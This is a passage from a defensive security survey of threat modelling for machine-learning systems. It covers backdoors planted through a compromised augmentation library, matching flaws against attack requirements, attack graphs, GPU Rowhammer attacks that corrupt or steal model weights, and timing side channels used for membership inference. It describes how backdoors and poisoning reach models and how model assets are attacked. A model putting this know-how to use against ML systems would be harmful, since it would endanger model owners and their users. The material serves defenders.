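Experiments support the link between the library and the backdoor. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built three backdoors into image augmentation routines, using simple image transforms, a generative network, and composition-based augmentation. In tests on a range of computer-vision benchmarks, a malicious routine was enough to plant a backdoor in a model, even when the stored dataset was clean. However, they wrote the malicious routines themselves and did not break into a library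 through a flaw, so their results cover only what happens once an attacker controls the routine. The security team has to establish whether a particular flaw gives that control, from details such as whether the attacker must already have an account on the training server.

The company should update the library, but it can also use the footprint to find other places to intervene. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that a defender need not fix a threat at its root. If the company suspects that someone has already exploited the flaw, and retraining the classifier would be too expensive, it could run a second model alongside the first and hold back advertisements on which the two disagree. The backdoor would remain, but the attacker would have to get the same picture past both models. This works only if the second model did not go through the same library.

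### The same flaw in validation

Suppose the company instead uses the library only in validation, when it tests the finished classifier on a separate set of pictures. The attacker can still run code, but the validation process only loads pictures, runs the classifier on them and writes a report. It never writes to the training set.

In the new footprint, the attacker can inspect the validation pictures, temporarily change the copies in memory, and make arbitrary changes to the validation results. None of this lets the attacker contribute to the training data, which a backdoor requires, so the flaw no longer makes a backdoor possible. The attacker could now steal the validation pictures, or falsify the report so that a bad classifier passes. If the false report led the developers to alter the training data, the attacker would have only some influence over that data.

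Before the company relies on this result, it has to check whether the validation process can write to the folder that holds the training pictures. A process that never writes pictures back in normal use may still have permission to do so, and an intruder who runs code inside it can use every permission it has. If the process can write to that folder, the backdoor is again a possible attack. Read-only access would rule it out provided the intruder cannot get around the restriction with another flaw, so the company has to check that too.

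The company also has to look at the rest of its footprint. If it retrains on uploaded advertisements, every advertiser can already contribute to the training data. The backdoor is then in scope whether or not the library has a flaw, so updating the library would not rule it out.

### How much work the method saves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 200 known vulnerabilities and wants to consider 60 attacks of five steps each. In the worst case, top-down analysis takes 200 × 60 × 5 = 60,000 judgements. In a bottom-up analysis, the company judges each vulnerability against the eight asset types, which takes 200 × 8 = 1,600 judgements. Somebody also has to write down each attack's requirements, and at an average of three per attack that adds about 60 × 3 = 180 entries. The total is 1,780, about 3% of the top-down figure.

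The difference in effort is largest when a new attack or vulnerability appears. A new attack requires another 1,000 comparisons from the top-down analyst, while the bottom-up analyst adds about three requirements. A new vulnerability requires 300 comparisons top-down and eight bottom-up. Software can do the matching, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report that they have built a program for it, though they describe the collection of attack requirements as work in progress.

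The footprint also helps the company find combinations of vulnerabilities. If 12 vulnerabilities let an attacker contribute to the training data and 7 others let an attacker change inputs, 84 pairs could support a backdoor. The company finds all 84 from 19 entries, without examining each pair.

This comparison still understates the relative work of the bottom-up method. A top-down judgement is often a quick "no", whereas a bottom-up judgement means choosing among nine capabilities and stating the constraints. If each combination of vulnerability, asset type and capability were a separate yes-or-no question, there would be 200 × 8 × 9 = 14,400 questions. The company also has to repeat the analysis at each stage where a flawed component runs, as with the augmentation library. The figure of 60,000 top-down judgements is also a maximum, and a team with good notes would need far fewer.

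Each entry is also an expert's opinion, and experts disagree. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, note this problem with DREAD, an older system in which analysts rate a threat from 1 to 10 on criteria such as potential damage and ease of exploitation. The ratings were so subjective that the results could be inconsistent, and DREAD is now suitable only for quick first assessments. Choosing between "limited" and "arbitrary" changes may be easier than choosing between a 6 and a 7, because an analyst can point to what the attacker can and cannot alter. But a mistake does more damage than in a top-down analysis, where a wrong judgement affects only one step of one attack. If an analyst wrongly records that the augmentation flaw allows only reading, every attack that relies on the flaw to change training data drops out of scope.

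### One attacker or several

Another weakness is that the matching rule checks each requirement separately and accepts any entry in the footprint that is strong enough, even if the entries belong to different people.

This makes little difference to the advertising company. The flaws in the DALI library require local access to the machine, which an employee might have and an ordinary advertiser would not, but an employee could meet both requirements by opening an advertiser's account, which is easy to do. The situation is different if a hospital pays an outside firm to label scans for a diagnostic model. A dishonest worker at the firm could contribute to the training data, but only hospital staff can submit scans to the finished model. The matching rule puts a backdoor in scope even though the worker would need help from inside the hospital to show the model a trigger.

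Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do advise defenders to consider different adversaries and to record which capabilities each could gain. A defender can use those records to run the match separately for each attacker k, with a separate footprint Fₖ. An attack is then in scope only if

∃k such that ∀r ∈ R, ∃c ∈ Fₖ: c ≥ r

This stricter rule removes the hospital's false alarm, but it also misses attacks by two people working together. A cautious defender might apply both rules and treat attacks found only under the looser one as requiring an accomplice.

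Neither rule accounts for timing unless the analyst records dates. An attacker planting a backdoor does not need both capabilities at once. The trigger has to be in the data before training ends, but the attacker can submit the forbidden advertisement months later. A thief who wants encrypted pictures needs a key that fits the files. If the old key leaks and the company re-encrypts the pictures under a new key before anyone copies them, the theft fails even though the thief gained both capabilities.

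The matching rule also doesn't account for how much money or effort an attack takes. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mention that a backdoor fails if the attacker cannot afford advertising space, but an analyst can express that only as a constraint on an entry. Two flaws may produce the same capability even if one takes months of careful measurement to exploit and any logged-in user can exploit the other. The method gives the company a list of attacks to investigate, but the company has to rank them some other way.

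### Attack graphs

Separate footprints are also hard to write, because attackers can move from one group to another. An advertiser who breaks into the training server gains an employee's access and can then exploit the augmentation flaw. Whoever writes the advertiser's footprint has to anticipate this.

Security researchers have long used attack graphs for problems of this kind. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) defines a logical attack graph as a directed graph that leads from facts about a system, through an attacker's actions and the privileges gained from them, to a final goal. MulVAL is an open-source program that generates such graphs from information about known vulnerabilities, the configuration of the network and its machines, and the security policy, using reasoning rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this also holds".

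For the advertising company, one rule might be that an attacker who can reach a web server with a certain flaw gains control of it. Another might be that an attacker who controls the web server can reach the training server, and a third that an attacker who can reach the training server and exploit the augmentation flaw can change training pictures. MulVAL applies the rules repeatedly, so a privilege gained under one rule can satisfy the conditions of another. The graph then shows the route from the public website to the training data.

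As written in pseudocode, the Intel algorithm goes through the list of attacks once and does not add the results of a successful attack to the footprint. But one attack on a model often makes another easier. For example, an attacker who extracts an approximate copy of the classifier can study it to design a better evasion attack. A defender could fix this by adding the result of every in-scope attack to the footprint and matching again until nothing new appears. Eight asset types and nine capabilities make 72 possible pairs, so this would take at most 72 rounds of additions. Tracking stages, attackers and constraints separately would raise this limit, but it would still be finite.

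Ordinary attack graphs have the opposite gap, as they describe machines well but models hardly at all. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) observe that the attack-graph tool MulVAL represents a computer by its software, services, file permissions and network connections. It therefore treats a change to a model's training data like a change to any other file, even though the attacker may be able to affect the model's decisions far beyond the machine that stores the file. The team, from Ben-Gurion University and the technology company NEC, extended MulVAL to address this. They modelled a production system on Uber's and Google's machine-learning platforms and identified 15 assets, including the raw data store, the labelling process, the model repository and the service that returns predictions.

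Bitton and colleagues also listed 11 kinds of access and 21 attack techniques, and stated which access and knowledge each technique needs. One technique is to copy the training data or the model directly through a conventional cyberattack. So by 2021 there was already a way to trace an ordinary software flaw to an attack on a model and to identify what that attack required. To rank the attacks, they had security experts help weigh attributes of the techniques in a severity score, which partly provides the ranking that the Intel matching rule lacks.

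Their labels are coarser, though. "Training data access" doesn't specify whether the attacker can read the dataset or change it. They use the label to mean writing to the dataset when they describe poisoning, and reading it when they describe privacy attacks. If the advertising company's validation process loaded the training set, a flaw in that process would let an attacker read the set. That counts as training data access, so an analyst who relied on the label alone could wrongly conclude that poisoning was possible. The Intel capabilities would prevent that mistake.

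Attack graphs also require more information. The company can describe its own network to MulVAL, but not the network of the firm that trained its starting model. The company can still use both methods by entering its assumptions about the outside model as facts in the graph and including "can contribute to the training data" as one of the privileges. Researchers continue to adapt MulVAL to newer systems. For example, *ATAG* (2025) uses it for applications built around AI agents.

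### Earlier methods based on assets

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call theirs the first bottom-up approach to threat modelling for AI, though earlier work had also started from assets. *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sorts assets into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. It describes 74 threats and lists the assets and security properties that each one affects. But ENISA largely left identifying vulnerabilities to later work, saying that this requires a specific use case, and touched only briefly on threats to the cloud services that most AI systems run on. A defender can learn from the report that poisoning threatens training data, but not whether a flaw in a driver or library makes poisoning possible.

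Mauri and Damiani's method, STRIDE-AI, uses the same six categories but examines particular systems more closely. STRIDE is Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each asset, the analyst works out how it could fail, which security property the failure would violate and which of the six threats could cause it. The analyst then works with the system's developers to determine the conditions under which the threat could occur. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) later presented a tool that guides and partly automates this kind of analysis. Compared with these methods, the Intel method adds graded capabilities and a stated minimum for each attack, which allows a program to do the matching.

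The grades can still mislead, as a case from Mauri and Damiani shows. A solar-energy company sends sensor readings to an outside platform, which trains a model to predict equipment failures. An attacker could try to tamper with the training data by injecting false readings or changing the labels on genuine ones. Devices at the power stations sign each reading, so the analyst can rule out injected readings. The company adds the labels afterwards, on its own platform, so the signatures do not protect them. In the Intel vocabulary, this attacker can make limited changes to the training data but cannot contribute to it. A program that ranks limited changes above contributing would report that the attacker meets the training-data requirement for a backdoor, even though the attacker cannot put a trigger into a signed reading. Whether changed labels alone would be enough depends on the attack, so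 the analyst has to write "labels only" beside the entry, and somebody has to read that note before accepting the result.

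## Experiments that alter AI assets through faults in GPU memory

Asset-level analysis depends on knowing what a flaw lets an attacker do. For a hardware fault, that knowledge comes from experiments and can change quickly. Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto published three studies of Rowhammer on the same model of NVIDIA graphics card, and the attacker gained more in each study than in the one before.

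### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second. The cells sit in rows, and reading a cell activates its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The program accesses only its own memory, so the checks that keep users out of each other's data do not stop it.

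Researchers found the fault in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago, and it has become easier to trigger as manufacturers have made the cells smaller. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in the newer DDR4. In the paper's own tests on a GPU, flipping a bit took about 12,300 activations. Modern memory has a defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a few rows at once, and attackers have evaded it on several generations of memory.

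Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and these differ from chip to chip, so an attacker cannot change whichever bit of a model they choose. They have to find a weak cell, and data worth changing has to be stored in it.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Developers often store a model's weights in half precision, which uses 16 bits per number. One bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent E between 0 and 31, and ten hold a fraction F between 0 and 1023. For ordinary values, the number is

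±2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

A weight of 0.01 has E = 8 and F = 287, which gives 2^(−7) × 1.28, or about 0.01. The top exponent bit is worth 16. If it flips from 0 to 1, E becomes 24 and the weight becomes 2^9 × 1.28, or about 655, which is 65,536 times too large. Flipping a bit in the middle of the fraction would have changed the weight only from 0.0100 to 0.0105.

Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and most trained weights are well inside that range, so an attacker who can turn a 0 into a 1 there has many targets. A neural network repeatedly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results. A weight made huge by this flip dominates its sum, so the next layer receives a meaningless number and the error spreads to the output.

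The first studies of this weakness assumed CPU memory. *Terminal Brain Damage*, by Sanghyun Hong and colleagues (2019), simulated bit flips. According to Lin and colleagues, it found that a single flip in the top exponent bit could reduce accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of a network's weights were vulnerable. A year later, *DeepHammer*, by Fan Yao, Adnan Siraj Rakin and Deliang Fan, used a chain of targeted flips instead of one. But most models run on GPUs, and it was unclear whether the attack would work there. GPU memory responds more slowly than CPU memory and refreshes at least as often, so an attacker has less time.

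### GPUHammer damages the weights

Lin and colleagues tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They searched four of its memory banks (blocks that operate separately) and found eight bits that they could flip. Cloud companies rent out the same card.

Eight bit flips were enough for the attack. In the researchers' scenario, the attacker is an ordinary customer with no special privileges who takes turns with the victim on one GPU. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair errors, is off. The victim runs one of five well-known image classifiers in half precision. The researchers tried four of the flips on each classifier and made 50 attempts with each flip, altering a different weight each time.

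Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit. In the most damaging of the 50 attempts, they cut every classifier's accuracy to 0.12% or less. One of them cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%. The test has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score about 0.1%. The other two flips hit the fraction and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The headline result is the worst of 50 attempts, so a single flip is less dependable than that result suggests. With one of the damaging flips, however, eight attempts were enough for an average relative loss above 99%. The attack did little damage to models that store weights in 32 bits, because none of the flips lined up with the top exponent bit in that format. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find one that did.

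An analyst reading this in July 2025 could have added to the adversary footprint that, if ECC is off, anyone who can run code on the same GPU as the model can make limited, temporary changes to its weights during inference. The changes are limited because the attacker has little choice of bit or weight, and temporary because reloading the model from storage repairs it. The attacker cannot read the weights, so this attack does not enable model theft.

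This capability is enough for sabotage but probably not for most backdoors, which need a particular change in a particular place. The analyst still should not rule backdoors out. The Toronto group cites a 2025 paper by Xiang Li and colleagues subtitled *One Bit Flip Is Sufficient for Backdooring DNNs* (deep neural networks). On a training machine, the damage also might not be temporary, because the software could save the damaged weight in the next checkpoint. The Toronto experiments covered only models that had finished training.

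### GPUBreach reaches the rest of the memory

*GPUHammer* named the GPU's page tables as another possible target. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. It also isolates users from each other, because a program cannot read another user's model weights if its own table has no entry pointing to them. NVIDIA's cards store these tables in the same GDDR6 memory as users' data.

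In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped a bit in a page table on the same model of card, again with ECC off. The damaged entry gave the attacker's program control of its own page table, which let it read and write anything in GPU memory. They then tested what an attacker could do with this access.

The researchers copied the weights of language models from a running inference server. The models came from four families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma). Each had about 16 GB of weights, and a complete copy took about a minute and a half. The researchers used the copies only to identify which family a model belonged to, which took another 15 minutes. They left rebuilding a functioning model and testing membership inference on the stolen weights to later work, but the copying alone harms a company that keeps its model secret.

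Lin and colleagues also damaged classifiers without changing the weights. PyTorch relies on cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and the library's program code is stored in the same GPU memory as the weights. The researchers searched 5,436 branch instructions (points where the code can take one of two paths) and found one whose removal cut the accuracy of all five classifiers they tested from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Running time changed by less than 7%. They call this stealthier than changing weights, because a check of the weights would find nothing wrong and users cannot normally inspect code on the GPU. Although this hides the cause, an operator who regularly tests the model on 20 pictures with known answers would notice the effect, because the model would get nearly all of them wrong.

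In a third experiment, the attacker recovered secret encryption keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. Such keys are not AI assets, but someone who already holds encrypted training data may need only the key to read it.

In the last experiment, the attacker used the compromised GPU to take over the host computer and gain root access, which is full administrative control. Many computers have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. It was on in this experiment but did not stop the attack, because it has to let the GPU exchange messages with its driver, and the driver acted on those messages without checking them. The takeover therefore relied on both a hardware fault and an ordinary software bug. The researchers confirmed the bug in a wide range of driver versions and on two other GPUs, where they simulated the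 bit flips because they could not produce real ones.

The footprint entry from 2025 now greatly understates what the attacker can do. The attacker can read and arbitrarily change every AI asset in GPU memory, including weights, users' inputs and the model's outputs. After taking over the host, the attacker can do the same to anything the host can reach, such as stored checkpoints or a training set, and those changes survive a restart. The attacker can also steal the model, and may be able to insert a backdoor if the machine trains models.

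The conference reviewers also thought the attacks on classifiers and keys added little, because the ability to read and write all of GPU memory "subsumes both". They noted that the researchers had shown real bit flips and a complete takeover on only one GPU.

Two other teams independently reached the host at about the same time. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes their attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which targeted two NVIDIA Ampere cards and gave full control of the host's memory. Both needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings, while GPUBreach did not. Because three groups reached the host, the basic result is unlikely to have depended on one laboratory's card.

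### GPUThor and memory with error correction

Turning on ECC was still a good defense. ECC can repair a single flip, and the early attacks produced so few flips that two almost never fell close together. Lin and colleagues listed GPUBreach as not working with ECC on, but they warned that attackers had beaten ECC in CPU memory by flipping three or more bits at once.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, disturbed GPU memory much more intensely than earlier attacks had. They tested four cards with GDDR6 memory, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, spending 24 hours on each of four banks per card. With ECC off, they found 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. The paper's headline figure is a 500 to 23,500 times increase in flips over earlier attacks, but this compares the new attack on the most vulnerable card, the A5000, with older attacks on an A6000. When the researchers ran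 the GPUHammer method and the new one on the same cards, the increase was 143 to 2,602 times.

With the GPUHammer method, taking control of page tables on the A6000 took 21.9 hours, nearly all of it spent looking for a usable bit flip. With GPUThor it took 1.1 minutes, and no card took longer than 1.2 minutes. A company could therefore no longer count on having about a day to notice strange activity.

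The ECC on these cards appears to protect memory in blocks of 16 bytes. If one bit in a block flips, the hardware repairs it. If two flip, it detects the error but cannot repair it. If three flip, the pattern can look like a single error somewhere else. The hardware then flips a healthy bit and reports a successful repair, so the data is left corrupted without any alarm.

The researchers could turn on ECC only on their own A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the option. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one silent error. The silent error and 26 of the 94 were suitable for attacking page tables. The researchers obtained root access to the host with ECC on. Preparation took about four days, and the final step took less than two minutes.

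Even a detected error on these cards stops every program on the GPU and makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error an hour on the A6000, and estimate that this could keep a cloud machine out of service for five and a half hours a day. After nine such errors in one memory bank, which took 18 hours, the card flagged itself as defective. When an operator sees that flag, the cause may be an attack rather than wear.

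A detected error limits the attacker more than a silent one. After a detected error, the attacker's program keeps running for only about 10 milliseconds. At the speed at which GPUBreach copied language models, it could read roughly two megabytes out of 16 gigabytes in that time, so stealing a whole model directly from GPU memory looks impractical. The program does have time to take over the host if the IOMMU is off, and the attacker keeps that control after the GPU stops. The silent error sets no time limit and allowed the takeover even with the IOMMU on, but the researchers found only one such error.

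With ECC on, an A6000 needs two lines in the footprint. Anyone who can run programs on the card for an hour or so can block access to the model. Someone who can run them for several days may be able to inspect and rewrite everything in GPU memory and on the host. The second line is partly an inference, because GPUThor demonstrated the same kind of memory access that GPUBreach had used on models, but did not steal or damage a model. GPUThor also assumed that the attacker was a user of a single-tenant machine, so it does not show that one cloud customer can steal from another with ECC on.

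News reports blurred some of these limits. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack gives root access on four cards with ECC on. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) correctly names only the A6000. A defender with A4000s could wrongly conclude from the first article that the attack had been shown to work on them with ECC on. The A4000 was one of the least vulnerable cards, and its behaviour with ECC on is unknown.

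### Server GPUs and other cards

The largest models train and run mostly on server GPUs with HBM, a type of memory made of stacked chips. The Toronto group has not flipped a bit in the memory of such a GPU.

| GPU | Memory | Result in the Toronto group's tests |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips with ECC off; host takeover with ECC off and on |
| RTX A5000, A4500, A4000 | GDDR6 | Flips with ECC off; not tested with ECC on |
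| A10, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | No flips |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No flips |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips |

These results give only limited reassurance. The researchers tested the cards in the last four rows with the GPUThor method on one gigabyte of memory, except the A100, which they tested only with the older and much weaker GPUHammer method. They say a different built-in defence may be stopping their attack, in which case a better attack might succeed. HBM is also vulnerable in principle. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory work in which other researchers used special test equipment to flip bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations.

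HBM3 and some other recent memory types also have error correction inside the memory chip. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards turn it on automatically if they support it. This error correction makes an attack harder, but the correction can still fail when several bits flip together, as researchers have shown with DDR5 memory in ordinary computers.

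Memory type alone does not show whether a particular card is vulnerable to bit flips. The A10 has GDDR6 memory and the same processor design as the A6000, yet it showed no flips. The A40, which the Tucano 2 developers used in preparing their data, also has GDDR6 memory, but none of the three studies tested it. An analyst would have to record its vulnerability as unknown, or assume it is vulnerable and turn on ECC.

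Weights can also pick up errors before they reach the GPU, because a host usually loads them through its own memory. The GPUThor paper's list of attacks on models includes *PRowhammer*, a 2026 study of bit flips that spread from the CPU to the GPU. A company with HBM cards therefore still has to consider the host's memory.

### What protection costs

ECC is easy to turn on, but according to Lin and colleagues, it slows GDDR cards by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of their memory. On a 48 GB card, that is 3 GB, enough for 1.5 billion half-precision weights. A company that needed 100 GPUs would need about 111 to do the same work if it lost the full 10% in speed. The GPUHammer team measured slowdowns of 3% to 10% on standard machine-learning tests, so many users would lose less. Two cloud providers were nevertheless renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

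NVIDIA published its first notice on 9 July 2025, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025). The company urged customers to turn on ECC and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, said the risk varied with the memory device, platform, design and settings. This was sound advice at the time. In April 2026, OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, responded to GPUBreach by telling its members to turn on ECC, keep drivers up to date and avoid sharing GPUs between users.

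The Toronto researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April. On 21 August NVIDIA issued new guidance, which OSG (2026) passed on four days later. A driver update alone does not fix the fault. Under the guidance, operators should still turn on ECC, but should not treat it as a complete remedy. They should also make sure that the IOMMU is on and restricting the GPU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance.

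ECC is still worth having. On the A6000, it raised the attacker's preparation time from about a minute to about four days, and it makes most failed attempts visible. The IOMMU is a useful second barrier. With ECC on, the researchers found 27 usable errors, and 26 of them led to a host takeover only if the IOMMU was off. NVIDIA says proper isolation can block or substantially limit the takeover, but "limit" is more accurate because of the silent error. Monitoring also has gaps. Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a silent error does not trigger the mechanism that retires damaged rows.

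Giving each customer a whole GPU stops customers from attacking each other's weights in GPU memory, but it does not stop a malicious program already running on the victim's own machine, which was enough for the host takeovers. More lasting remedies would have to come from manufacturers. Memory could count the activations of every row and act before bits in neighbouring rows flip, and the driver could keep page tables away from users' data and check every message it gets from the GPU.

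### A correct label with a short life

In July 2025, an analyst could have correctly written that anyone sharing the GPU could make limited changes to a model's weights, and that ECC prevented this. By the following spring, someone sharing the GPU could read and rewrite anything in its memory, and by late August ECC no longer ruled that out. People had learned to do more with the same fault in the same cards.

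Later work also put some smaller assumptions in doubt. The GPUHammer paper says that two NVIDIA features would stop its attack. One divides a GPU's memory between customers, and the other, confidential computing, gives a whole GPU to one protected virtual machine. The GPUBreach paper lists the effect of both features on its newer, stronger attack as "unknown". An analyst who copied GPUHammer's conclusion into a footprint and never revisited it would now be relying on a defence that nobody had tested against the newer attack.

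The GPUHammer paper named page tables as a possible target, and attackers had already targeted them in Rowhammer attacks on CPUs. Researchers had also bypassed ECC in CPU memory as early as 2019. A careful reader in 2025 could therefore have expected attacks that target GPU page tables and attacks that bypass ECC in GPU memory, though not when they would arrive.

For each hardware fault, it seems better to record two capabilities than only the strongest one anyone can imagine. The two are the capability that somebody has demonstrated and the one that experience with similar hardware makes plausible, recorded with the date, the card and the settings. If only the strongest imaginable capability were recorded, almost every fault would be listed as allowing arbitrary changes to everything, and the footprint would no longer help a company decide what to fix first. With two capabilities, the A6000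 entry from 2025 would have read "limited changes to weights, demonstrated with ECC off; control of page tables plausible, as on CPUs". A company with a very valuable model could have planned for control of page tables, while one with a replaceable model could have waited.

Defenders also have to notice when an entry needs revision. A new CVE is the usual signal, but GPUThor has none because NVIDIA and others treat Rowhammer as a general property of DRAM, not a defect in one product. A security team that reopens its analysis only when a new CVE arrives would still list ECC as the remedy.

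## Experiments that read AI assets through side channels and leftover data

A page-table attack such as GPUBreach lets an attacker copy a model's weights directly from GPU memory. Most leaks reveal much less, such as some timings or a few fragments of numerical data, and the attacker must infer details about the model, its training data or its users from them.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues break such an attack into two steps. In their example, an attacker indirectly inspects a model by timing it as it runs, then infers its architecture from the timings. If nobody can connect the timings to the architecture, the leak is real but does not enable an attack on the AI.

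The severity of a leak is hard to judge because it depends on both what an attacker can observe and what they can infer from it. The first depends mostly on the hardware, so the chip's maker can measure it. The second depends on the model, the software around it and what the attacker already knows. Inference can also become easier with no change to the hardware, for example when someone trains a better classifier on the same measurements. An analyst therefore needs to know what an attacker can observe, what anyone has managed to infer from it, and under what conditions.

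### Training-data membership

Membership inference, which means finding out whether a record was in a model's training set, usually relies on the model's answers or confidence scores. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, did it using only timing. They studied Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix-multiplication unit in the cores of Intel's Xeon server processors since the fourth generation. To save power, the processor shuts the unit down in stages when it is idle, and powering it back up takes time. One multiplication took about 50 clock cycles when the unit was already powered up and up to 20,000 when it had been idle for a long time. A program on the same core can therefore time its own multiplications to learn whether another program has used the unit recently.

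The attacker can use this to learn about the training data only if the victim runs an early-exit model, which saves work by stopping partway through its layers if it is already confident of the answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early-exit model stops early more often on those. The attacker submits a record, sees from the matrix unit whether the model stopped early, and guesses from that whether the record was in the training set.

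The researchers built a 24-layer language model that could stop after layer 12. Their attack used these early exits to infer whether an example was in the training data, and it was right 81% of the time. It recognised 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. A cleaner timing signal would not fix these errors, because the researchers could already detect early exits in such a model with 100% accuracy. The errors arose because a model is sometimes confident about examples it has never seen and unsure about ones it was trained on.

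A false positive rate of 16% makes most of the attack's flags wrong when few of the candidates were in the training set. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 patient files, of which 100 were used in training. The attack would flag 78 of those 100 and 1,584 of the other 9,900, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. The attack is more useful to someone who already has good reason to suspect that a particular record was used, such as a publisher checking for its own books.

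The same leak can reveal which part of a mixture-of-experts model handled an input. Such a model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each input. In a test with two experts of different depths, the researchers could always tell which one had run when the depths differed by eight layers or more. Accuracy fell to 82% at a difference of four layers and to 46%, no better than guessing, at two. The method would probably not work on models whose experts are all the same size, which is a common design.

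Kalyanapu and colleagues also found more than a dozen places in popular machine-learning libraries where the code uses the matrix unit only under certain conditions. Each could leak information, but the researchers built working attacks for only some of them. An analyst who finds one of these libraries in a product still has to check whether those conditions depend on anything secret.

Programmers of encryption software usually prevent timing leaks with constant-time code, which performs the same operations whatever the secret is. With this approach, an AI model that normally runs 2 of its 16 experts would have to run all 16 and discard most of the results, which could take eight times as long. The researchers instead measured the overhead of controlling the matrix unit's power.

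| Defence | Extra power | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the unit fully awake | 12% | None |
| Hold it at the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Hold it at the second stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Keep it in the deepest stage | None | 35% |
| Reset it at each change of program, under 10 changes a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Reset it at each change of program, about 1,000 changes a second | 11.6% | 30% |

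One of the researchers says in NC State's news release, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, that the overhead of such interim fixes is unacceptable in production. That is fair for a machine that switches programs constantly, but the table shows that a machine that rarely switches could have the protection with almost no overhead.

### Weights and architecture

The same group found a second leak in AMX. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the unit finishes sooner when more of the numbers it multiplies are zero. A batch of 1,000 multiplications took about 54,000 cycles with no zeros and about 38,700 with all zeros. In the experiment, the attacker was an ordinary user of the same server, possibly on a different core, who sent inputs to the model and timed the replies. The attacker's success rate at identifying which of 64 weights were zero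 was 60% after five minutes and 100% after 50 minutes.

This result is much narrower than theft of a model. The attacker learned which weights were zero but not the values of the others. The network also had only one layer, so the attacker's inputs reached the weights unchanged, whereas in a deep network earlier layers would transform them first. Even without that difficulty, at 64 weights in 50 minutes, a model with a billion weights would take roughly 1,500 years. Dizani and colleagues suggest that the pattern of zeros could help someone design better evasion attacks, but they did not test this. In an adversary footprint, this attack would count as indirect inspection of some weights.

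Keeping the unit awake helps defend against the attack but uses 2.6% to 12.3% more power. An operator can also limit how many queries each user may send, though this slows honest users as well as the attack. Adding noise to the model's answers or rounding its confidence scores does not help, because the attacker never uses the answers or scores.

Older attacks on weights and architecture measured power or electromagnetic emissions. A chip's power draw and the field around it vary slightly with the numbers it processes. An attacker can record these variations while a model runs and compare them with what each possible layer or weight should produce. *CSI NN* by Lejla Batina and colleagues (2019), which Kalyanapu and colleagues cite, reverse-engineered the architecture of neural networks from electromagnetic emissions. Dizani and colleagues point out that the early attacks of this kind required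 physical access. Anyone who buys a smart camera has that access to its chip, but a stranger would have great difficulty getting it to a GPU in a guarded data centre.

Attackers can sometimes learn a processor's power use through software, without a physical probe. The Platypus attack read it through Intel's energy-reporting interface, until restrictions on that interface shut out ordinary users. Hertzbleed needs no power readings. Processors adjust their speed to their power use, so an attacker can learn something about the power from the timing. A defender whose old notes say that power analysis needs physical access should check whether that is still true of their processor.

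### One conversation, from leftover data to readable text

Each group of processing units in a GPU has a small, fast memory called local memory, where programs keep numbers they are about to reuse. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left. Google found the same flaw in some GPUs from Imagination. The flaw, CVE-2023-4969, is a conventional vulnerability. To exploit it, an attacker only needs to be able to run ordinary GPU programs on the same machine.

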